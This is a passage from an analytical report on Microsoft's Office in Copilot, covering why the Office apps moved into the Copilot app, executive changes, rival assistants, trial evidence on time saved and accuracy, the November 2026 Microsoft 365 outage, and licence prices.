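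The four activities roughly match the parts of the Copilot app: Chat for asking, Cowork for handing over, Code for building and Autopilot for following up. Word, Excel and PowerPoint have no activity of their own because a document can come out of any of the four. In the September announcement, reprinted in *Microsoft debuts new Copilot app* (Gibson, 2026), Spataro gave a more specific reason for including the apps. He said people would avoid broken formatting, stray versions of a file and having to rebuild the context in another app.

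Suppose an employee asks a chatbot for a budget, downloads the workbook and corrects two figures in Excel. To get more help, the employee has to upload the corrected copy, and the chatbot replies with a third copy. With an editor beside the conversation, the employee can correct the figures there without passing copies back and forth.

Copilot's side pane in Word also avoids separate windows, by putting the conversation beside the document. The complaint about separate windows is a good argument for joining the two, but not for putting the apps inside Copilot instead of the reverse.

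A better argument for the Copilot app is that some work doesn't fit in one file. Spataro's examples of Cowork tasks include a launch kit and a financial close package (the set of reports a finance team produces at the end of a period). A launch kit might need a Word brief, an Excel budget and a set of slides. Word's side pane is an awkward place to ask for all three, because two of them aren't Word documents. Microsoft's argument is much weaker for someone writing a single report, for whom Copilot in Word may work just as well.

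In April 2026, Microsoft took Copilot out of Word, Excel and PowerPoint for people without a paid licence. That decision also suggests that scattered tools, its stated reason for putting the apps inside Copilot, were not its only concern.

### What Nadella means by a new operating system

Nadella described the plan more ambitiously on 25 September, when he wrote on X that Microsoft was building Copilot as "a new OS for work", covering every model, type of device and task (Constantin, 2026, *‘A new OS for work’*). He used the phrase again in his Ignite keynote in November. In *Microsoft wants to make Copilot the 'new OS for work'*, Kelly (2026) took him to mean that Copilot would become the base layer for all knowledge work rather than just an assistant.

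An operating system, such as Windows or macOS, is the software that runs a computer's other programs. Copilot isn't one in the technical sense, since it is itself an app and needs an operating system underneath it. But it does some similar jobs for office work:

| What an operating system does | The nearest equivalent in Copilot | Where the comparison weakens |
|---|---|---|
| Starts programs | Home takes a request, Auto may suggest Cowork, and documents open beside the conversation | The user describes a result instead of choosing a program |
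| Holds files | The Library lists recent documents | OneDrive stores them, whether or not anyone uses Copilot |
| Manages permissions | Copilot follows each user's access rights, and Autopilot has an identity of its own | Microsoft 365 and Entra ID do most of the enforcing |
| Hosts other firms' software | Copilot accepts plugins and uses models from OpenAI and Anthropic | A plugin extends Copilot and isn't a full program in its own right |
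| Shares out computing power | Auto decides which model to use and how much effort to spend | The work happens in data centres, so money is the main limit |

The comparison works best for other companies' software. According to Quickenden, Copilot has a single registry for plugins from Microsoft, its partners and its customers. Microsoft has also released Copilot Managed Runtime, which hosts the small apps that employees build with Code. Spataro argued in September that the unit of office work had so far been the file, and that Code added another, the purpose-built app. If he is right, companies will need somewhere to run thousands of these apps, and Microsoft wants them to use Copilot.

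The comparison is weakest for files and permissions, which belong to Microsoft 365 and would work without Copilot. Copilot may be more like the desktop, with its start menu, file window and search box through which people reach everything else. Quickenden similarly describes a shift from AI inside the apps to AI as the workspace.

On a PC, people open Word from the desktop. If Copilot is to take over the desktop's role for office work, people have to be able to open Word documents from Copilot.

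Nadella had made a more general version of the argument in June, in an interview with the technology analyst Ben Thompson. According to 卜's Chinese account, *微软CEO深度访谈*, he said software was still alive but companies had to rebuild it for AI agents. Older business software combined the data, the rules for working on it and the screen in one subscription. Nadella thought that model had stopped working. Office in Copilot looks like a small example of separating those parts. The file stays in OneDrive and the familiar editing controls remain, but Word's own window becomes optional.

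There are reasons to be sceptical of the plan. TechSpot's *Microsoft wants Copilot to become an "OS" that writes your documents* compared it with Project Aion, a leaked Microsoft experiment with an actual operating system built around Copilot, where people would have run apps and created documents by chatting. Microsoft appears to have shelved that project. It had also just dropped its Copilot+ PC brand after finding that consumers didn't care about "AI PCs". TechSpot wondered whether Home, Code and Autopilot would be dropped too.

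That record is a good reason to treat "OS for work" as an ambition. Microsoft is also some way from keeping its promise to cover every type of device, since it had recently moved document editing on phones out of the Copilot app. Still, if Aion resembled the new app as closely as TechSpot thought, people at Microsoft were already trying out the idea of putting apps underneath an assistant before Nadella had a slogan for it.

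### Too many Copilots

Outside observers often start with the problem that customers couldn't tell Microsoft's Copilots apart. In *Microsoft unveils Copilot super app, targeting business users with AI agents*, Herrera (2026) wrote for Fortune that the new app followed an effort to merge a "sprawling collection" of products that critics said had confused people. Customers had also complained that different versions of Copilot behaved inconsistently, Parker (2026) wrote in *Microsoft Consolidates AI Leadership Towards a Unified Copilot Vision*.

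Microsoft probably wanted to simplify a confusing set of options. At the start of 2026, a licensed employee who wanted help with a document could use the Copilot pane in Word, Agent Mode, Copilot Pages or, with early access, the Word agent. There were also two Copilot apps with almost the same name.

Confusion on this scale explains why Microsoft merged the two apps, dropped the name Agent Mode and is retiring the separate Word, Excel and PowerPoint agents. But it is a poor reason to add an editor to the Copilot app, because that gives people one more place to edit a Word document, besides desktop Word and Word on the web.

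Microsoft's decision to put the apps inside Copilot is indirectly connected to its earlier decision to combine the old Office hub with its chatbot. The combined app could access a user's files and answer questions about them but couldn't edit them, so adding an editor was an obvious next step.

### New leaders and a return to business customers

Microsoft merged its Copilot teams before it put the apps inside Copilot. On 17 March 2026, Nadella put the consumer and business versions of Copilot under one executive, Jacob Andreou. According to GeekWire, Andreou had spent eight years at the social media company Snap and about a year at Microsoft, where he led the consumer Copilot. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, moved away from Copilot to focus on building AI models.

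In *Announcing Copilot leadership update*, which contains messages from Nadella and Suleyman, Nadella told employees that the aim was to turn a collection of products into one integrated system. He listed four parts of the Copilot system: the Copilot experience, the platform underneath it, the AI models and the Microsoft 365 apps. He was already describing Word and Excel as parts of Copilot eight months before the general release of Office in Copilot. He added that team boundaries would follow the design of the product.

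Leadership on the Office side also changed. That March, Rajesh Jha, who ran the Experiences + Devices division, and Nadella told staff in *Microsoft announces Experiences + Devices leadership changes* that Jha was retiring after more than 35 years at the company. Ryan Roslansky, Perry Clarke and Charles Lamanna took charge of the Microsoft 365 apps and the Copilot platform.

By June, Andreou oversaw more than 11,000 people, according to *The 33-year-old ex-Snap exec Nadella is trusting to fix Copilot* (Constantin, 2026). *The 33-year-old executive Satya Nadella is trusting to save Microsoft’s AI strategy* (Herrera, 2026) reported that he was also cutting surplus versions of Copilot. He told Fortune that the technology was moving so fast that plans for the next six to twelve months no longer really existed in the way they used to.

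On 1 October, Millward (2026) reported in *Microsoft's Ryan Roslansky To Exit, Copilot Maker Shifts Leadership* that Roslansky, whose group included Office, Outlook and Teams, would leave at the end of the year. Two executives would now report to Lamanna and another to Andreou. Two weeks later, Parekh (2026) wrote in *AI* that Lamanna ran both Office and Copilot.

The March changes probably made the move easier, because the people responsible for Word and those responsible for Copilot were now on the same leadership team. But the changes don't explain why those people wanted an editor in the Copilot app. Roslansky's departure can't explain it either, since Microsoft had shown the new app six days before that news came out.

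When Microsoft introduced the new structure, it also changed who Copilot was for. In April 2025, Microsoft's *Your AI Companion* (2025) presented Copilot as "an AI companion for everyone" that would look and feel different for each person, depending on their needs and values. It didn't win a large audience. In March 2026, GeekWire cited estimates from the web-traffic firm Statcounter that put Copilot's share of worldwide chatbot use in the low single digits, far behind ChatGPT.

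By September, Microsoft was aiming its most capable technology at business customers, which Herrera called a return to basics. Annie Pearl, a Copilot vice-president, told Fortune that Microsoft wanted the app to become "an all-in-one productivity suite".

This change helps explain why Office went into the app. People only occasionally need a spreadsheet editor in a general-purpose companion, but they expect one in an app marketed as a productivity suite. The change also returned Microsoft's focus to customers who already kept their files and email with the company. Its chatbot for the general public had to compete with ChatGPT without much help from that data.

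### A paid assistant that few people bought

Another common explanation is that too few customers were paying for Copilot. In March 2026, about 3 per cent of users of Microsoft's business subscriptions had a paid Copilot licence, by GeekWire's count. Microsoft reorganised the Copilot teams as it rushed to improve the assistant and get more people to use it, according to Reuters' *Microsoft rejigs Copilot teams, freeing up AI chief for superintelligence push* (2026).

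In the summer of 2025, customers were telling Microsoft that Copilot was buggy and not good enough at automating work in Excel or PowerPoint, according to The Information's *How Microsoft’s New Office Chief Fixed Copilot and Won Over Nadella*. Lamanna responded by proposing that Microsoft pay Anthropic for its models. In Parekh's summary of the article, Lamanna recalled that the idea was "heresy" at the time, because Microsoft had relied on its partnership with OpenAI.

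Slow sales and poor results explain Microsoft's improvements to the assistant much better than they explain the new editor. Opening a workbook in a different app won't fix a formula that Copilot got wrong. Customers needed better models and better software for turning the models' output into edits, and Microsoft could supply both without moving the apps into Copilot. It largely did so by adding Anthropic's models from September 2025 and making agentic editing the default inside the Office apps in April 2026.

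Sales could still have played some part. An employee who opens Copilot every day to find their files is more likely to notice its other features, and the employer may then be more willing to renew the licence. But none of the reporting on the slow sales shows that customers had held back from buying Copilot because they couldn't edit documents in the app.

### Rivals that make Office files

Competition gives Microsoft a stronger reason to move the apps into Copilot. Microsoft long ago published the specifications for modern Word, Excel and PowerPoint files, so other companies' software can create these files without Office. Rival assistants can make finished files by writing code, as Microsoft's Office Agent did.

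OpenAI had a similar product by July 2025. Its ChatGPT agent could research a question on the web, run code and return an editable spreadsheet or set of slides. A year later OpenAI unveiled its own "super app", as Herrera noted in September. Foley grouped it with Microsoft's new app and a similar one from Anthropic. According to her, such apps are meant to keep customers within a single environment for chat, longer tasks and coding.

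Anthropic has given its assistant, Claude, several ways to work with Office files. In September 2025 Claude gained the ability to create and edit Word, Excel and PowerPoint files in a conversation. The following month Anthropic introduced Claude for Excel, an add-in that works in a side pane in Excel. It can explain formulas, trace errors and change cells in the open workbook. Claude Cowork, introduced in January 2026, let a user give Claude access to a folder on their computer and hand it a whole task. Claude could then read and change the files and add new ones, without the user opening Word or Excel.

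Google is in a different position because it has its own office suite. It offers its Gemini assistant in side panels in Docs, Sheets and Slides, and since January 2025 has included it in Workspace business subscriptions instead of selling it as an extra. People can also edit Microsoft's file formats in Google's apps. In March 2025 Google added Canvas to the separate Gemini app, which let people draft and revise text beside the conversation, then export it to Docs.

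Of the three, OpenAI and Anthropic are probably the more direct threat to Office as the place where people start a task. Suppose an analyst asks Claude for a sales forecast, gets a finished workbook and requests two changes in the same conversation. The analyst may open Excel only to look at the result. The analyst's employer may keep its Microsoft subscription because it still needs software to display the file, but the analyst did the work in Anthropic's product and will probably start there again next time.

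A better Copilot pane in Excel does little about this, because the analyst reaches it only after opening Excel. To compete, Microsoft needs an assistant that people open at the start of a task. It can set that assistant apart from a file-making chatbot by including its own editor, with live co-editing and the permissions the analyst's company already uses. This is the best of the outsiders' explanations for why Microsoft moved the apps as well as improving the assistant.

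The evidence that competition drove the decision is partly circumstantial. Herrera saw the new app as a way for Nadella to stop AI rivals from sidelining Microsoft's productivity products, and Foley's view was similar, but both were interpreting Microsoft's motives from outside the company. Andreou told Fortune that this was one of the most intensely competitive periods in technology in 20 years, but he didn't connect that to the decision about Word and Excel.

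Microsoft's plan was also public before OpenAI unveiled its super app, so Microsoft can't simply have copied it. Fortune reported on the plan in May, and Nadella promised the app at the Build conference in June, a month before OpenAI's announcement. If a rival product did influence Microsoft, it was more likely Claude Cowork, which appeared in January. By March, Microsoft had used the technology behind it to build its own Cowork.

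Anthropic is therefore both a competitor and a supplier. At Ignite, Spataro presented this as a strength, arguing that no single AI lab is the best at everything and that customers shouldn't have to choose one. But the models themselves can give Microsoft only a limited advantage, because Anthropic can also offer them to office workers directly through Claude. Microsoft can add the editor, the customer's files and the rules about who may see them, and Office in Copilot puts all of these in the same window as the model.

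## How does work on documents change?

With Office in Copilot, a person can ask for several files at once and then spend most of their time checking them. Whether this is quicker than making the files one by one depends on how good Copilot's files are and how long they take to check.

### A monthly sales report, done two ways

This example and its figures are invented. A sales manager has to report October's results to the directors in a workbook, a one-page memo and five slides. The manager starts with September's workbook, a few emails about a late delivery and a list of 1,200 orders from the firm's sales system.

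Both versions of the example use Copilot as it was in late 2026. Comparing the 2023 side panel with the new app would credit the app with improvements that came from better models, which people working in Word, Excel and PowerPoint also received.

In the Office apps, the manager starts in Excel and asks Copilot to tidy the order list, total it by region and compare the totals with September's. After looking over the workbook, the manager opens Word and asks for a memo based on it, then opens PowerPoint and asks for slides based on the memo.

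In the Copilot app, the manager describes all three files in one request, and Copilot may suggest moving that request to Cowork. The manager then opens each finished file beside the conversation and corrects it.

| Step | Starting in the Office apps | Starting in the Copilot app | What can go wrong | What the manager should check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gather material | The manager picks the main files | Work IQ finds them, unless the manager names them | An old order list or a missing email | File names, dates and the period they cover |
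| Build the workbook | Copilot edits it in Excel, and the manager reviews it before going on | Copilot builds it as part of the whole task | Refunds that count as sales, or a formula that misses some rows | The total against the sales system, and a sample of the formulas |
| Write the memo | Copilot drafts it in Word | Copilot drafts it from the workbook it has just made | A wrong figure, or an invented reason for a rise or fall | Every number, and the evidence for every explanation |
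| Make the slides | Copilot drafts them in PowerPoint | Copilot drafts them from the other two files | A misleading chart, or a missing caveat | Chart labels and scales against the workbook |
| Approve and send | The manager | The manager | The directors get an old version | The version, and who can open it |

Suppose sales rose 5 per cent, from £1.20 million in September to £1.26 million in October. If Copilot writes a formula that misses the last 50 orders, worth £60,000, the workbook will show £1.20 million for October, and the directors will read in the memo that sales were flat.

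A manager working in the Office apps has a natural chance to notice an error after finishing the workbook and before asking for the memo. In the Copilot app, the workbook, memo and presentation may all be ready before the manager has looked at any of them. If the workbook has a bad formula, all three files can contain the same wrong figure, which looks reliable because they agree. The manager has to compare the figure with a source outside the files, such as the sales system's own monthly total.

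Working app by app, by contrast, is more likely to leave different figures in different files. If the manager corrects the workbook after making the slides, the slides will still have the old figure until someone changes it. In the Copilot app, the manager can ask for the correction in all three files in the same conversation, though it's still worth opening each one to check.

The manager can compare one total in a minute, but checking an explanation takes longer. If the memo says that the late delivery held back sales in the north, the manager has to find out whether it did. A directors' report may contain a dozen such claims.

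### How much people use Copilot in their documents

Microsoft's most recent usage figures date from April 2026, when it made agentic editing the default inside Word, Excel and PowerPoint. Microsoft reported these changes over the previous month:

| App | Tries per user per week | Retention of new users | Rate of thumbs-up ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word | +52% | +11% | +21% |
| Excel | +67% | +50% | +65% |
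| PowerPoint | +11% | +36% | +25% |

Microsoft gave no starting figure for the 67 per cent rise in Excel, which could reflect someone going from three tries a week to five. People may also try more often because the first answer was wrong. The higher thumbs-up rate makes that less likely here, although it includes only people who click a rating. These figures are good evidence that people preferred the new version of Copilot in Excel to the old one, but they don't show how much time it saved or whether the workbooks were right.

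Use in Excel and PowerPoint had been low before then. In late 2024 the British government gave Copilot licences to 20,000 civil servants in 12 organisations for three months. The Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025) reports that use peaked at 71 per cent of licence holders in Teams, 23 per cent in Excel and 24 per cent in PowerPoint. One use in 30 days was enough to count, so even at the peak about three-quarters of licence holders had not used Copilot in Excel for a month, though some of them may rarely have opened Excel at all.

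### Does it save time?

The strongest evidence on time use comes from a randomised experiment reported in *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025). Between September 2023 and October 2024, 66 large firms recruited 7,137 workers, and a randomly chosen half were given Copilot for six months. Three of the paper's four authors worked at Microsoft Research. The measurements come from the activity records of Microsoft's apps, so they don't depend on workers' own estimates. *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025) is an earlier analysis of the same experiment that covered just over 6,000 workers at 56 firms, so two sets of figures are in circulation.

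The clearest effect was on email. Before the experiment, the average worker spent 11.7 hours a week on it. A licence cut that by 1.3 hours on average, including those who hardly used Copilot. For workers who used it in at least half of the weeks, Dillon and colleagues estimated a cut of 3.6 hours, or 31 per cent.

The results for documents were much weaker. Workers with Copilot didn't spend less time in Word, and the number of documents they completed hardly changed. Across all documents, they finished slightly sooner, but the difference could easily have been due to chance.

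Documents with several authors were an exception. They took about 12 days from creation to completion, and regular Copilot users finished them roughly three days sooner. There was no gain for documents that people wrote alone. Dillon and colleagues suggest that people may have been more comfortable using AI to keep up with their co-authors' edits than to draft text. If so, putting a shared document beside a conversation with Copilot could help teams more than people writing alone. But the figures measure calendar days, so some of the gain may have come from shorter waits between contributors rather than less work.

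The experiment provides little evidence about workbooks or slides. The researchers concentrated on Teams, Outlook and Word because they thought early generative AI suited the tasks in those apps best. Participants also used Copilot less in Excel and PowerPoint.

Civil servants in the British trial thought they saved an average of 26 minutes a day. The Government Digital Service calculated this from a survey with 7,115 responses, in which users chose among time ranges, from less than five minutes to more than an hour. It used the middle of each range and counted the highest as 60 minutes. Users estimated the largest saving, 24 minutes, for drafting documents, and 19 minutes for presentations. About 17 per cent noticed no clear saving.

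A more recent publication, Markson's *Copilot trial* (2026), gives a slightly lower figure of 19 minutes saved a day, on average, by staff in a trial at the Department for Work and Pensions. The department's *An Evaluation of DWP’s Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026) covered 3,549 staff and used a comparison group as well as a survey of Copilot users. It came out in January 2026, but the trial had ended in March 2025.

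The 1.3 hours a week saved in the randomised experiment come to about 15 minutes per working day, on email alone. This makes the civil servants' estimates believable as a total, but most of the saving may not have come from Word, Excel and PowerPoint.

The Department for Business and Trade looked more closely at individual tasks. It had 1,000 licences from October to December 2024 and asked the holders to keep a diary for a week. According to its report, *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025), 300 people returned usable diaries, and 82 per cent of them had volunteered for Copilot. For each task they recorded how long it took and how long they thought it would have taken without Copilot.

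The evaluators then made two deductions. They counted time as lost if someone didn't use what Copilot produced, so 20 minutes on discarded slides became a loss of 20 minutes. They did the same with tasks that people had taken on only because they had Copilot.

Drafting a document still saved 1.3 hours on average after these deductions, down from 1.5. The saving on data analysis fell from 2 hours to 0.6, and the saving on presentations fell from 0.8 hours to nothing.

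Most of the fall for data analysis came from the extra tasks. Counting all the time spent on them as a loss is harsh, because an analysis that nobody would have attempted before can be useful, but it doesn't shorten anyone's working day. In the sales example, Copilot might make it easy to add a breakdown by product that the directors never asked for, and the manager would have to check that too.

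The Department found no robust evidence that the time people saved had made them more productive, although it hadn't collected much data on this. Some staff said they used the time for more strategic work. Others went to training sessions or took a walk at lunchtime.

The three British results are not independent, because both departments took part in the cross-government trial. All the studies that measured time predate agentic editing, the current models and Office in Copilot.

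### Is the work any good?

The Department for Business and Trade also watched staff do short tasks while sharing their screens, in six sessions with Copilot users and five with similar colleagues who didn't have it. An analyst then scored the results out of 5 without knowing who had used Copilot.

| Task | Accuracy, with and without Copilot | Quality, with and without Copilot | Minutes and seconds, with and without Copilot |
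|---|---|---|---|
| Data analysis in Excel | 1.5 and 2.7 | 1.5 and 2.7 | 25:01 and 20:33 |
| PowerPoint slides | 1.5 and 5 | 1 and 2 | 10:47 and 18:30 |
| Summarising reports | 4 and 2.5 | 4 and 3 | 12:37 and 41:34 |
| Writing emails | 4.3 and 4 | 4.7 and 3.5 | 7:30 and 7:43 |

Copilot did very well at summarising but badly with spreadsheets and slides. In Excel, its users were slower and less accurate than colleagues without it. In PowerPoint, they finished almost eight minutes sooner, but their slides were much worse.

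Each of these averages comes from only a few people, so one weak Excel user could change the result. The Department for Business and Trade treated the sessions as a supplement to the diaries. The sessions are also two years old, and the models have improved a great deal since, so the scores are a poor guide to what Copilot would do with the same workbook today.

One finding is less dated than the rest. People who kept diaries believed that Copilot saved them time on data analysis, while people under observation took longer with it. Users may be bad at judging how much time they save. They may notice that a spreadsheet appears in seconds but not count the half-hour spent finding out why a column is wrong. This is a reason to be cautious about any survey of time savings, including surveys of the new app.

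The same problem affects opinions about quality, because users are judging their own work. In the trial at the Department for Work and Pensions, 73 per cent of users said the quality of their work had improved, Markson reported. They may have been right, especially about emails and summaries.

The time spent checking also varied by task. In the Business and Trade diaries, half of the emails took less time to check than usual, while 30 per cent of the slide tasks took more. Across the whole pilot, 22 per cent of people said they had come across false or misleading information presented as fact, and 43 per cent said they hadn't, though some of them may have missed it.

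Agentic editing probably makes slides and workbooks quicker to produce and better on average. It also gives people more to check, because one request can now change several sheets. A manager who asks Copilot for one formula can check it by reading it, but if Copilot rebuilds the whole workbook, the manager needs a list of the changes. Microsoft only began giving Excel users a way to step through those changes in the autumn of 2026.

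### Who gains least

People with complex workbooks have the most to lose from a small mistake. In a financial model with 30 linked sheets, changing an assumption on one can alter a result on another that nobody is looking at. The British trial found that Copilot struggled with complex or data-heavy work. In April 2026, Microsoft still listed more reliable editing of finance spreadsheets and legal documents among its next steps. If a workbook depends on macros, its owner will probably have to stay in desktop Excel anyway.

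Strict templates cause a similar difficulty in Word and PowerPoint. A government department may require particular headings, numbering and standard paragraphs, and a contract may need wording that a court has already interpreted. Microsoft says Copilot in PowerPoint follows a company's templates. But a lawyer has to read every line of a legal draft, so one that is almost right can take as long to read as one with several mistakes. Legal and policy staff at the Department for Business and Trade found Copilot useful for simple tasks but not for the main part of their jobs. One of them said it was important "that every word is right".

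The last group is people who already have a quick way of working. If the sales manager has used the same workbook for six years, producing October's report may mean pasting in the new orders and changing a few sentences. The manager trusts the workbook because its formulas have worked 70 times, and a new one built by Copilot would need checking. It would be better to ask Copilot to update the existing file, which it can do in Excel or in the new app.

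Habits also affect where people use Copilot. In the British trial, more than 55 per cent of survey respondents never used Business Chat, the part of Copilot that was separate from their documents and email. That could be a bad sign for an app that starts with a conversation, although people had less reason to open chat at the time because it couldn't produce a finished Office document.

Learning a new way of working takes time too. At the Department for Business and Trade, people who spent at least two hours teaching themselves Copilot were more satisfied with it, though those already keen on it may have been more likely to practise. Most amounts of formal training made no clear difference. The employer also seems to matter. In the randomised experiment, average use ranged from 6 per cent of weeks at one firm to 75 per cent at another, and a worker's firm predicted their use better than their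 previous work patterns did. Dillon and colleagues thought training and management might explain the gap but couldn't measure either.

### What users have said

Civil servants mostly liked Copilot. In the cross-government survey, 82 per cent said they wouldn't want to go back to working without it. At the Department for Business and Trade, 72 per cent were satisfied and fewer than 1 per cent dissatisfied, although 19 per cent didn't answer the question.

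Some of the warmest comments came from people who find office work harder than their colleagues do. A user with ADHD said Copilot had "levelled the playing field". Another, who had a hearing disability, said they could take a sip of water in a meeting without worrying about missing something. A user with dyslexia called it "not revolutionary" but said it had made them more confident about writing reports.

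Slides were the main disappointment, with people satisfied in only 54 per cent of the cases where they used Copilot for them, against 80 per cent for all tasks. Some staff limited their use because of AI's environmental impact. Others worried about where their information went, and one compared Copilot to an Alexa that is always listening. Some staff who had tried to read the guidance confused Microsoft 365 Copilot with Copilot Chat. Many who were unsure of the policies were overly cautious and used Copilot less.

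Those worries may grow with Office in Copilot, where Work IQ searches a person's emails and files without the person selecting which ones to open. But a single app may be easier to understand than several products with nearly the same name.

These people were reacting to the 2024 version of Copilot. By the start of December 2026, Office in Copilot had been generally available for less than three weeks, too little time to learn whether people will change how they write a monthly report.

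### The outage of November 2026

Much of Microsoft 365 stopped working properly five days before Microsoft announced the general availability of Office in Copilot. According to 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026*, the outage lasted from 16:20 UTC on Thursday 12 November until 16:10 the next day. Constantin (2026) reported in *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* that it reached 74 countries.

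The outage hit Exchange Online, the service behind Outlook email, hardest. Most users couldn't open their mailboxes on a computer, a phone or the web. Early reports listed Teams as affected alongside Outlook, partly because Teams had what looked like a separate fault that morning, as Millward (2026) described in *Microsoft Works To Address Massive Outage Across Copilot, Teams*. But Teams chats and meetings kept working for most people, according to Office Watch's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026).

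The cause was a fault in the gateway, a set of servers through which people connect to Exchange Online and many other Microsoft 365 services. In July, Microsoft had installed a custom Windows update on these servers. Under heavy load, the update made tasks inside a server compete for the same resource until the server froze. Servers with more processor cores, which run more tasks at once, were more vulnerable. Microsoft had tested the update on machines with fewer cores and missed the problem.

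The update ran without trouble for more than three months, until North America reached its busiest hours while some of the gateway's servers were out of use and Teams traffic had moved to the gateway that Exchange uses. Microsoft's preliminary account blamed the servers being out of use on an unrelated fault the day before, but its final *Post Incident Report* (2026), from 20 November, attributes it to planned maintenance.

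When a server froze, the system sent its traffic to healthy ones, which then froze as well. Within two hours, more than 80 per cent of the servers had stopped responding. Engineers restarted them, but the backlog of traffic overwhelmed them again. The change they needed to undo was months old, so the usual tools for undoing recent changes didn't help, and engineers had to write a new update to reverse it.

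Copilot was on the final list of affected services, along with OneDrive and SharePoint, where Office in Copilot keeps its files. Office Watch says these services had problems mostly in the parts that rely on Exchange Online. Copilot therefore probably still worked for some requests, such as a question about a file, but requests that needed someone's email or calendar were more likely to fail.

Word, Excel and PowerPoint weren't on the list. The desktop versions run on a person's own computer, so a workbook stored there should have opened as usual. It was less certain that a file stored only in OneDrive would open, or that the Copilot pane inside the apps would work.

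If the sales report had been due that Friday, the manager could probably have finished it in desktop Excel, as long as the order list was already on the computer, but emailing it to the directors would have been harder. In the Copilot app, the manager might have been unable to get the emails about the late delivery, or even to open the workbook. Very few people would have had this problem in the app, because only some early-access customers had the new editor by then.

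The outage didn't start in Copilot, and Microsoft said AI hadn't caused it, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft apologizes for outage affecting Outlook, Teams, and Microsoft 365*. A gateway failure can interrupt more of a person's work when their documents are in the Copilot app, since the conversation, the source material and the editor all need the connection. Moving documents there doesn't make such a failure more likely. To keep working during an outage, companies need the desktop apps, local copies of important files, and staff who can build a workbook by hand. That skill may become less common if people get used to asking Copilot.

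Nadella apologised on stage at Ignite, Kelly (2026) reported in *Satya Nadella issues apology to customers in wake of Microsoft 365 outage*. Microsoft declared an internal "Code Red", according to Hale (2026) in *Microsoft declared an internal 'Code Red' after historic M365 outage*. According to 365Fanatic, some of the planned repair work runs into 2027, and some has no date yet.

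## Who pays what under the new licences?

Organisations pay a fixed monthly price for each user's Copilot licence, which covers chat and Copilot's help inside Word, Excel and PowerPoint. They pay by usage for the longer jobs that people hand to Cowork and similar agents. Office in Copilot very probably comes with the paid business licence. For most other people, Microsoft's published documents don't make clear whether they get it.

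### What each kind of customer gets

Microsoft's *Flexible Copilot plans for every organization*, the price page for smaller firms, lists about 30 features, but Office in Copilot isn't among them. Spataro didn't name a licence when he announced its general availability, and neither did Microsoft in its November summary. This table's answers about Office in Copilot are therefore partly inferred from what else each plan includes.

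The prices are US list prices per month. Business prices are per person and assume a yearly commitment.

| Customer | Price | Office in Copilot | Copilot inside Word, Excel and PowerPoint | Other AI functions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person with a free account | $0 | Unclear | No | Chat in the free version of the Copilot app |
| Personal subscriber | $9.99 | Probably | Yes, up to a monthly limit | Chat; Copilot in Outlook |
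| Family subscriber | $12.99 | Probably for the plan's owner; unclear for other members | Owner only, with 60 AI credits a month | Chat; Copilot in Outlook for the owner |
| Premium subscriber | $19.99 | Probably for the plan's owner; unclear for other members | Owner only, with higher limits | As Family, plus early access to Code |
| Worker without a Copilot licence, more than 2,000 users | No extra charge | Unclear | No | Chat with web data and uploaded files; Copilot in Outlook |
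| Worker without a Copilot licence, smaller organisation | No extra charge | Unclear | Yes, with limits | Chat with web data and uploaded files; Copilot in Outlook |
| Small firm adding Copilot Business to Microsoft 365 | $21, or $18 in the first year | Very probably | Yes | Work IQ, a choice of models and ready-made agents; Cowork, Code and Autopilot cost extra |
| Small firm buying Microsoft 365 and Copilot together | $23.50 (Standard) or $32 (Premium) | Very probably | Yes | As above |
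| Small firm buying Copilot Business alone | $21, or $18 in the first year | Unclear | Unclear | Chat and Work IQ; Cowork, Code and Autopilot cost extra |
| Large firm with a Copilot seat | $30 on top of Microsoft 365 | Very probably | Yes | As Copilot Business |
| Large firm with the E7 suite | $99, with Microsoft 365 | Very probably | Yes | As Copilot Business |

Paying business customers seem the most likely to get Office in Copilot under their licence. It already covers the two things the feature combines, Copilot in the Office apps and the creation of Office files in chat. Microsoft also announced the feature at a business conference, so it would be odd to leave these customers out.

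Office Watch's *Microsoft's Copilot Super App* (2026) reported in September that Office in Copilot would reach consumers "in the coming weeks", but did not say which plans would include it. Herrera reported that the app has a free version, but that people need a subscription or a workplace licence for the full range of features. It is unclear whether the free version will include the editor.

Access is least clear for workers who have Microsoft 365 but no Copilot licence. They can use Copilot Chat, and Microsoft is making file creation an ordinary part of it, so they may well be able to ask for a Word document. It is unclear whether they can then edit that document beside the conversation, because Microsoft's comparison of Copilot Chat with and without a licence covers company data, agents and speed, but not the new editor. For now, the surest way to find out is to open a document in the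 Copilot app and try to type in it.

The vendor guide *Microsoft Copilot Pricing & Licensing Guide for Business* (IntuitionLabs, 2025) gives a price of $99 for E7, Microsoft's most expensive suite. Buying E5 and a Copilot seat separately would cost $90 at list prices, so E7 is worth the money only to firms that would use its other products.

### Small firms have the most choices

Copilot Business is the version for organisations with up to 300 seats. The add-on normally costs $21 per seat per month, but Microsoft is charging $18 for the first year to customers who buy between 1 July and 31 December 2026. At those prices, a firm with 50 seats would pay $10,800 in the first year and $12,600 in the second.

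Firms can also buy Copilot and Microsoft 365 together, in bundles that Microsoft began selling on 1 December 2025. Business Standard costs $14 alone and $23.50 with Copilot, a difference of $9.50. Buying the two separately would cost $32, even with the first-year discount. But Microsoft limits promotional prices to the first year, and its price page lists no later price for the bundles, so it is worth finding out the second-year price before signing up.

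Paying monthly costs 5 per cent more. Since 1 March 2026 firms have also been able to buy Copilot Business one month at a time, at a 20 per cent surcharge, according to Topedia Blog's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Business with Monthly Commitment* (2026). This raises the $21 price to $25.20. A three-month trial for ten people would cost $756, compared with $2,520 for a full year at the normal price.

In early December, Microsoft began selling Copilot Business to firms with no Microsoft 365 subscription (Hale, 2026, *Microsoft will now sell business Copilot without you needing a Microsoft 365*). The price is the same $18 for the first year and $21 after that, according to *Microsoft Copilot Business Now Sells Without Microsoft 365* (KBY Technologies, 2026). Microsoft's price page has existed in two versions, only one of which restricts the add-on to existing Microsoft 365 customers.

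This makes the missing rule about who gets Office in Copilot more important. A firm that runs on Google's apps could now buy Copilot for its staff. But Microsoft's price page lists the Office apps and OneDrive storage only with the bundles, and Office in Copilot keeps its files in OneDrive. If these customers get the editor, they will be able to work on Word and Excel files without subscribing to Microsoft 365. Otherwise, Copilot will be able to write a Word document for them, but they will need another program to edit it.

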